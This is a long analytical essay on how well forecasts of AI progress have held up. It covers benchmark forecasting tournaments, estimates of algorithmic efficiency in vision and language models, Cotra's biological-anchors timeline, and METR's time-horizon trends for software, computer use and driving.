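Forecasting benchmark scores avoids most disputes about whether a milestone has been reached. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four tests in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per test. They gave a probability for every range of scores, so Steinhardt could check both their best guesses and their confidence.

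Two tests used text and two used images or video:

- MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. A system has to produce the answer itself, without multiple-choice options or a calculator. A question might ask how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5 (there are 15). The best system in August 2021 solved 6.9%, and Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50%.
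- MMLU is the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
- Something Something v2 contains short videos of people handling objects. A system must name the action, such as pushing something from left to right. It often has to follow the movement, because a single frame would not reveal the direction.
- The attack-resistance test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. An attacking program changes the pixels too slightly for a person to care about but in the way most likely to mislead the network. The score is the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly.

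The last column below compares the actual number of errors with the number the forecast implied.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Errors compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 43% fewer |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 24% fewer |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 9% fewer |
| Attack-resistant image classification | 70.4% | 66.6% | 13% more |

The MATH and MMLU results were far outside what the forecasters had thought likely, while the other two were surprising but plausible under their forecasts. Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecaster could be, which may explain part of the failure on MMLU. It cannot explain the failure on MATH, because Steinhardt paid a separate group with a strong record to forecast MATH without such limits, and the June 2022 score was already near the upper quarter of what that group expected for 2026.

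The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning step by step, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. Google published the result on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier.

### The 2023 round and what came after

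By June 2023 the record had risen to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both with versions of GPT-4. This time Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts, which were much more accurate than the forecasts from the year before. The MATH result was slightly below the middle of his range, and the MMLU result was somewhat above the middle. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did about as well as he did or slightly better.

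The Hypermind forecasters again predicted too low a score on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give about 74%. Their MATH forecast was reasonable this time. Steinhardt's review did not cover the two visual tests, so it can't be used to compare vision and language a second time.

Some longer forecasts had also failed by then. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected the best MATH score to be just over 50% in June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The best score passed that level two years early. In another tournament, generalist forecasters with strong track records at first thought a MATH score above 55% by 2024 was very unlikely. AI specialists did better, which suggests that knowing about recent research helped.

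In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH. The rules of Steinhardt's contest excluded such tools because a program can try a thousand possible answers and avoid much of the reasoning the problems are meant to require.

### Whether the field or the age of the test mattered

In 2022 the forecasters made their two largest errors on the text tests. They may have underestimated progress on language in particular, or they may have erred more because these tests were the newest. MMLU dates from 2020 and MATH from 2021, whereas researchers had been working on the visual tests for longer. With a new test, forecasters have few past scores to extrapolate from, and researchers may not yet have tried the obvious improvements. The tournament had no old text test and no new visual test, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

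Four tests would in any case be too few to show that the size of the errors depended on the field. If it did not, the two largest errors would still both fall on the text tests one time in six. MATH and MMLU were also not independent, because the same advances in large language models raised scores on both.

Earlier results suggest that scores in both fields can rise quickly when a test is new. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. Scores on SQuAD in language and on ImageNet object detection in vision also improved sharply within about a year of their introduction. A forecaster who had looked at such cases in 2021 would have allowed for a large jump on MATH, though these cases are memorable partly because the jumps were large.

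More recent forecasts have not always underestimated progress on new tests. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the score from 2% to 24%, and its announcement during the survey period may have helped some forecasters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, the forecast was 88%, but the best system reached only 80.9%.

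None of the tests in that survey measured image or video recognition. The closest was OSWorld, in which a system carries out simple tasks on a desktop computer and often has to read the screen. Forecasters expected a score of 60%, and the result was 72.6%. They made a larger error on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. That mistake was about the companies' incentives and had little to do with whether the task used text or images.

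## Efficiency gains measured on ImageNet and applied to language models

In surveys and tournaments, people judge when a system will pass a particular test. Other forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a system with roughly human abilities, and when a laboratory could afford it. For this they need to know how fast researchers are reducing the computation needed to train equally good systems. In 2020 almost the only figure for this rate in neural networks came from ImageNet, and Ajeya Cotra used it in a well-known forecast of AI in general.

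### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. If a new network matches an old one's accuracy after half as many operations, efficiency has doubled.

A record score can come from a better method or a bigger computer. Comparing the number of operations needed to reach a fixed score isolates the effect of the method. It also gives every task the same unit, whereas BLEU points in translation cannot be converted into percentage points on ImageNet. That makes efficiency an attractive candidate for a trend that carries over from one field to another.

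Forecasters also like it because it multiplies with raw computing power:

effective compute = operations used × gain in efficiency since a base year

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied a roughly 300,000-fold increase in the operations used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold increase in what each operation achieved. This would mean effective compute grew about 7.5 million times. They called the result more speculative than the rest of their paper, since the 25-fold figure came from small image classifiers and the 300,000-fold figure from the largest systems of any kind.

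### Matching AlexNet with a 44th of the computation

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, first trained their own copy of AlexNet, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They then trained public versions of later networks on the same pictures and noted when each one caught up:

training computation = operations per picture × pictures in the training set × passes through the set

The table shows the networks that have held the efficiency record. A figure below 1 means the network needed more operations than AlexNet.

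| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more computation per image than AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the training data to reach the same accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet could match AlexNet's accuracy with a 44th of the training computation, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, the rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

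Part of the 44-fold gain depends on how Hernandez and Brown ran the comparison. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for shrinking the learning steps in most of the later networks, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Reducing the final gain by that factor would lengthen the doubling time to 19–24 months.

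The choice of accuracy target affected the measured rate of improvement less than feared. After four years, matching the more accurate ResNet-50 took a tenth of the computation, and efficiency doubled every 17 months.

Efficiency improved much faster in translation than on ImageNet. A 2017 transformer matched the 2014 encoder-decoder system with 1/61 of the computation, which means efficiency doubled every 6 months. Progress tends to look fast over a short period around a major invention, but this can explain only part of the difference. During ImageNet's own early burst, from AlexNet in 2012 to GoogLeNet in 2014, efficiency doubled about every 11 months.

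Hernandez and Brown suspected that efficiency had improved at similar rates on other tasks with heavy investment and obvious progress, because most of the techniques behind the ImageNet gain, such as ResNet's shortcuts, were not specific to images. They were much less sure about tasks that had seen little progress. They also thought that the factor of 44 understated the advance, because it covers only gains made after a system first reached the target. No system before AlexNet had matched its accuracy, so the figure leaves out the computation that the methods of 2011 would have needed to do so.

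### How Cotra used the ImageNet rate

Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* summarises her 2020 report. She first estimated how much computation such a model would take with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as a guide. She then adjusted that amount for each later year:

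computation needed = computation needed with 2020 methods / gain in efficiency since 2020

computation affordable = spending × operations per dollar

The forecast is the year in which the second quantity overtakes the first. Because nobody knows how to compare a brain with a training run, Cotra used six different comparisons, or "biological anchors". The lowest is based on the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, and the highest on the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Three others assume an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and differ in its "horizon", the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to the network has helped. The last assumes a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes.

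Each anchor had its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit.

| Anchor | Weight in the forecast | Computation needed halves every | Largest possible gain after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Network with a short horizon | 15% | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Network with a medium horizon | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 times |
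| Network with a long horizon | 20% | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 times |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low. Every halving time in the table is longer than the 16 months measured on ImageNet, Cotra's main source. Her two supporting figures came from software for a standard set of optimisation problems, whose running time had halved about every 13 months for 21 years, and from a colleague's reading of an older review of six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

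Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress than these rates. The figures came from narrow problems with clear scores that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could measure how efficiently one could be trained, and progress would have to come indirectly from methods developed for image classifiers or language models. Such a model might also need to combine vision, language and control of movement, so halving the compute needed to train it would require advances in several partly separate areas.

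These are reasonable grounds for caution about any rate taken from a single benchmark, but they all favor a lower estimate of efficiency gains. Hernandez and Brown had noted that their method missed the gains that first make a new ability possible, which is a reason for a higher estimate. Cotra's explanation cites their ImageNet figure but leaves out the translation result from the same paper.

She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input to the forecast, and she expected many readers to change her numbers. In the post that released the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were still changing and that the report might well contain errors. The model's median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

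### A second estimate from ImageNet

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, measured the same quantity without retraining any networks. They collected the published accuracy, training computation and amount of training data of more than 120 image classifiers, and fitted a formula to all of them at once. In the formula, accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and along another as effective data grows. Effective compute depends on the calendar as well as on the number of operations:

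ln(effective compute) = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(operations)

Doubling the operations adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. One year of better methods adds 0.159, as much as about one and a half doublings, so efficiency doubles every 8 months. Refitting on many random resamples of the data gave an average doubling time of 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

This is almost twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's rate, although both concern ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons for the difference. They argued that AlexNet's score is an easy target, which makes progress look slow, because even an old method can reach an easy target with some extra computation. An old method might never reach the best modern scores. They estimated halving times for several levels of top-1 accuracy to illustrate this:

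| Top-1 accuracy to match | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The accuracy target matters near the record, but it cannot explain the gap between the two studies. At AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give 7 to 8 months, about half the other study's 16.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other reason was that retrained copies of old networks benefit from modern software, which makes the old methods look better than they were. Hernandez and Brown agreed that their copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial weights than the original. Erdil and Besiroglu also had faster software libraries in mind, but these perform the same operations in less time, so they would affect the comparison only for networks whose computation had to be estimated from training time.

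Chance may be the simplest explanation for the difference, since 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months. The samples also differed, because Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks that a computer had helped to design, such as EfficientNet, which achieved the 44-fold gain.

### The same approach applied to text

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, carried the approach over to language. They gathered about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores at predicting words in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank's news text. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for network size and training data, and let both terms shrink with time:

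L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

- L is the loss in predicting the next word.
- E is the floor.
- N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the amount of training text.
- A and B set how much loss comes from having a finite network and finite text.
- α and β set how quickly those two losses fall as N and D grow.
- Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year.
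- a and b set how quickly better methods reduce the two losses each year, with N and D unchanged.

The rate of progress follows from the ratio of the new numbers to the old ones. After t years, the first loss has shrunk by a factor of e^(−at). A smaller network can then match the original, with N × e^(−at/α) weights. That is half as many weights when

t = (α / a) × ln 2

and the same holds for text with β and b. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so savings on weights and on text multiply. If the weights needed halved every 24 months and the text every 12, then after two years a model would need half the weights and a quarter of the text, hence an eighth of the computation. Computation would be halving every 8 months.

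That is close to what Ho and colleagues found. Their preferred model gave 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 14, which they summarise as 8 months. The later conference version of their paper keeps the 8 months but gives a 90% interval from 2 to 22, so the pace is less certain than the first figures suggested.

The preferred version of the formula leaves out the floor because the data were insufficient to estimate it reliably. Leaving out a floor may have greatly distorted the exponents for text in the study by Hestness and colleagues, but Ho and colleagues report that including one made no practical difference to the doubling time. A harder problem is that the formula does not separate the effects of better methods from those of better text. If developers trained on cleaner data in 2023 than in 2015, the resulting improvement counts as algorithmic progress.

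### Eleven years at different rates

Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in long-range forecasts. The table shows each rate applied to the eleven years from 2012 to 2023.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in eleven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slower anchors | 36 months | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| Cotra, faster anchors | 24 months | 1.4 times | 45 times |
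| Hernandez and Brown, ImageNet | 16 months | 1.7 times | 300 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, ImageNet | 9 months | 2.5 times | 26,000 times |
| Ho and colleagues, text | 8 months | 2.8 times | 90,000 times |

Eleven years allow about eight halvings at a rate of one every 16 months, and more than sixteen at one every 8 months. The second rate is twice the first, but its total gain is about 300 times as large.

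The choice of measuring method also made more difference than the switch from images to text. Over eleven years, the two ImageNet estimates differ by a factor of 86, while the newer one, with a rate of 9 months, differs from the 8-month estimate for text by less than a factor of 4. A forecaster in 2022 who applied Erdil and Besiroglu's vision rate to language would have been about right, while one who used Hernandez and Brown's would have been far too low.

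The close match between 9 and 8 months is weaker evidence for a common rate than it looks. Erdil and Besiroglu were on the team that studied language, and the two studies used much the same method, so any bias in the method would affect both numbers. The intervals are also wide enough that one field could have moved several times as fast as the other. When Hernandez and Brown applied their method to both fields, they got 16 months for images and 6 for translation, but their translation figure comes from only one pair of systems, whereas Ho and colleagues used hundreds.

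### Why Cotra's rate was too slow

Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's inputs with what happened after 2020, using John Crox's 2025 review of a later model built on hers. Crox took his figures from Epoch AI, which had five more years of data. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, but she had assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a threefold gain. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of that gap.

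Cotra's adjustments account for the smaller part of her error. The unadjusted ImageNet rate, a doubling every 16 months, is a gain of 68% a year. On the same logarithmic scale, her reduction of that rate to 30% explains about a third of the gap between her figure and a threefold gain. The rest comes from the ImageNet rate itself, so a forecaster who used it unchanged would still have predicted much too little progress.

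Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which most of the simple improvements had already been made, while work at the frontier is hard and leaves more room for simple improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu's table supports this only in part. The halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84% accuracy, and the tenfold difference appears only at 88%, about the level of the best networks of the time. The estimate at that level depends on guessing how old networks would perform with far more computation than anyone gave them.

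The model also used single fixed values for the halving times. *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forum post, argues that these should have been ranges that could change over time. With a range as wide as Erdil and Besiroglu's 4 to 25 months, the forecast would have given early dates a higher probability.

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040, but a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten points out that none of the five or so changes she listed was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. One was a lower bar, since a system able to automate AI research might be enough.

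When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the later model, its forecast moved to 2030, which shows how sensitive such forecasts are to growth in effective compute. The change does not confirm the rest of the model, which still depends on how much computation a human-level system needs. Cotra could only estimate that amount from brains.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations assume that an invention reduces compute by the same factor at every network size, so a design that halves the compute a small network needs should also halve it for a large one. The savings from many inventions vary with size, and in those cases even a single field doesn't have one rate of efficiency improvement.

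Suppose the removable loss of an old design falls in proportion to C^(−0.10), where C is the computation used, and that of a new design falls in proportion to C^(−0.12). If C = 1 at the size where the two designs are equally good, then the old design needs C^1.2 operations to match what the new one does with C. The saving is a factor of C^0.2:

| Computation, relative to the break-even size | Saving from the new design |
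|---|---|
| One thousandth | 0.25 times (the old design is better) |
| Equal | None |
| 1,000 times | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 16 times |

If laboratories increase their computation a thousandfold over several years, the saving grows fourfold even though nobody has invented anything new. A study that compares models by date would count this growth as algorithmic progress, but a test on small networks could find none.

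There are signs in both fields that a design's efficiency depends on its scale. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers at small sizes, and that the two designs improve at different speeds as they grow. In vision, Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature transformer performed poorly when given only as much computation as a digit recogniser from 1989. They therefore preferred to compare networks at the sizes their designers had used. Hernandez and Brown's fixed target kept the comparison at roughly the scale of 2012, which could be another reason they found a slower rate.

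Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents differ between designs or change over time. These fitted the data about as well as their preferred formula, which has fixed exponents, so it is unclear from the data how much of the gain depends on scale. Better methods and larger budgets also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Extending the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold saving, but no pair of models in the data shows a saving that large. Ho and colleagues warn that their result is not good evidence that a tiny modern model could match a far larger one.

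The transformer alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of about 7 (interval 3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The formula behind this estimate assumes that the transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every size, so it would miss most of the kind of growth shown in the table above.

### Faster estimates since 2025

Several more recent figures for language models seem to agree with the 8 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, which is a halving every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold yearly gain, or a halving every 7½ months, in *Price of Progress* (2025). The post argues that the agreement is misleading because the three figures describe different things. Gundlach and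 colleagues, for example, worked from the prices of open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, so their figure reflects the cost of using a model more than the cost of training it. These costs need not fall at the same rate, although Hernandez and Brown did find similar rates for them on ImageNet.

Other estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), or a halving every 4.6 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training computation needed for a given level of ability falls. One way of averaging the trends gives 60 times a year and another gives 16. Its forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1.7 times a year also measures catching up, since it tracks the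 computation needed to match AlexNet's earlier score, but the fastest of these estimates is 35 times as large.

Although algorithms improved quickly, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the gains in language models up to 2023 to larger networks and more data, and only 5% to 40% to better methods. They excluded steps after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and getting a model to reason step by step, which can greatly improve what a trained model can do.

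The share of improvement due to better methods also shrank over time, both in language and in Erdil and Besiroglu's study of ImageNet. Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because laboratories increased their computing power faster than their methods improved, since the methods did not clearly improve more slowly after the transformer was introduced. So even a correct rate of algorithmic progress, applied from one field to another, would predict only part of the improvement.

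## Task-length trends compared across software, computer use and driving

Efficiency rates measure the resources needed to reach a score, but they give little idea of what a system with that score can do. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a more tangible measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes with 50% success. Researchers can time people on almost any task, so the measure looks well suited to comparing fields. METR compared fields this way in July 2025, and later results allow a partial check of that comparison.

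### How the time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the human times come from their successful attempts. Each model tried every task about eight times.

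For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which links the chance of success to the length of the task:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β, which is 1.8 for a slope of 0.6, about the average in these data. A model with a horizon of one hour and that slope would have these chances:

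| Human time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

The same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

The best model's horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these figures don't measure how long an AI spends working, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on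 every two-hour task.

Like human baselines, time horizons depend on which people researchers choose. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The main tasks use times from people new to the project, so the horizons are longer than they would be with times from experienced staff.

### Estimating horizons from existing benchmarks

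METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses nine existing benchmarks and almost no new experiments. The benchmarks selected had public scores for many models and some basis for estimating human times. The evidence for human times was sometimes thin. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from the MATH benchmark, solving 24, and for a programming benchmark he used his typical times from practising for job interviews.

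When a benchmark reported separate scores for easy and hard questions, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to determine both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction matched the actual score. On multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

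The assumed slope matters more the further a system's score is from 50%. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and a system solves 90% of them. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon is just over two hours, but with a slope of 1.2 it is 36 minutes. METR found that the shortcut exaggerated how fast horizons had grown on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. On METR's own tasks, where the assumed slope was right on average, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

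### Similar growth from very different starting points

| Field | Best horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and software | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not measurable | – |

The software trend therefore held beyond METR's own tasks. Computer use, in which an agent operates a desktop or a website for the user, lagged software by about two years but grew at a similar pace. That lag is consistent with the 50-fold gap in task length, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling.

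Visual perception may explain only part of the gap. Inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in more than 75% of the failures examined for OSWorld, the main test of desktop use. But agents also lagged on WebArena, a test of website use in which they can read a page's code instead of looking at a picture of it.

METR found exponential or faster growth in every field it could measure, although its formula makes this pattern easier to find. The formula uses the logarithm of the horizon, so when the log-odds of success rise steadily, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

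METR cautioned that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train on similar tasks, and that designers may choose fields where they expect progress soon. It also noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out. Computer use was the only field with a short horizon, so METR could not tell whether lagging fields generally catch up or stagnate. The study included no image classification, but METR suggested adding ImageNet in later work to get a longer trend.

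### Video length and difficulty

The time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a time horizon above 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR left the benchmark out of its main analysis.

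A long video may contain a lot of footage irrelevant to the question. METR tested this explanation on CG-Bench, whose designers had marked the relevant segments of each video. It ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions, and success fell by only 0.9 percentage points for each doubling of the relevant footage, a decline that could easily be due to chance. METR suspects that questions about long videos need about as many steps of reasoning as questions about short ones. People can also skip ahead, so the length of a video is a poor estimate of the time a person needs to answer.

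The failure doesn't show whether video understanding is ahead of software or behind it. The problem also occurs outside vision. The price of a freelance programming job, which might also seem to measure its difficulty, did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could complete it.

### Driving

For driving, METR used the average time between disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over. If they occur at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, then

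p(no disengagement in t minutes) = e^(−t/k)

This probability is 50% when t = k × ln 2, where k is the average, so an average of 60 minutes gives a horizon of 42 minutes. METR used data from Tesla owners' surveys and tracking apps, and converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. By this measure, Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or 1.5-fold, compared with eightfold a year for a four-month doubling time.

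Tesla drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would bias the figures. METR considered it a bigger problem that Waymo, probably far ahead of Tesla, did not publish the necessary data. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017. Even 1,000 miles at city speed would mean a horizon of about 23 hours, when language models could barely manage tasks of a few seconds. METR was unsure how to interpret Waymo's claim, but a slow growth rate does not by itself mean that driving lags behind software, because its horizon may already have been long.

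Unlike the software figure, the driving figure mostly reflects reliability. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they are separate pieces of work. A long drive resembles such a series more than it resembles a long programming project. A car must be very reliable before it can do without a driver. If a system needs help once an hour on average, it must improve 100-fold to finish 99% of one-hour drives unaided, which would take 11 years at Tesla's rate.

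Newer figures show rapid deployment. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports about 450,000 Waymo trips a week in five US cities. In China, Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides, up 175% in a year. These numbers depend on fleet size, permits and demand as well as how well the cars drive. The cars also operate mostly in good weather, and people can take over remotely. The figures suggest that Tesla's trend is a poor guide to the whole field, but they don't give a better estimate of how fast reliability is improving.

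### The software trend after 2025

Software time horizons then grew faster than the seven-month trend. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. The data were weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

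The same month, Ajeya Cotra predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the previous leader, though the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but had become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

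Progress was less clear on work that a program cannot score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer to the required standard than those of a year before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with company data on real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios are right, moving from benchmarks to real work within one field can shorten the horizon almost as much as moving from software benchmarks to computer use.

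Growth rates in time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long tasks take humans to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's statement that computer use grew at a similar rate to software is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how far computer use lagged behind.

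### Whether computer use kept its distance

OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and people completed 72% of them. Stanford HAI reports that the best AI score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% by the end of 2025, which cut the error rate by 62%. GPT-5.4 had passed the human score by May 2026, scoring 75% on Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, without the extra access to code that some agents use. The best agent of any kind scored 90.2%.

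Part of the rise may come from repairs to the test. OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version released in July 2025, fixed more than 300 faults, according to gentic.news. The human score comes from the original version, and people might do better on the corrected one.

METR's method gives rough estimates of the time horizons implied by these scores. The next table assumes that every task takes a person two minutes and shows how much the estimates depend on the slope.

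| OSWorld score | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 second | 12 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 66.3% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 75% | 25 minutes | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 86.0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 6 minutes |

With METR's slope of 0.6, the computer-use horizon in August 2026 was about 16 minutes. Software models passed that level between May 2024, when GPT-4o was at 6 to 9 minutes, and March 2025, when the best model was at about an hour, so computer use was 17 to 27 months behind. The other two slopes give lags of about 12 to 16 months and about 27 months. The lag is less uncertain than the horizon because software horizons grew so fast that a 20-fold difference in horizon corresponds to little more than a year.

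Computer use thus appears to have trailed software by about as much as METR estimated, or somewhat less. The growth rate also fits, since at a slope of 0.6, the rise from 66.3% in late 2025 to 86.0% in August 2026 is almost two doublings of task length in eight or nine months.

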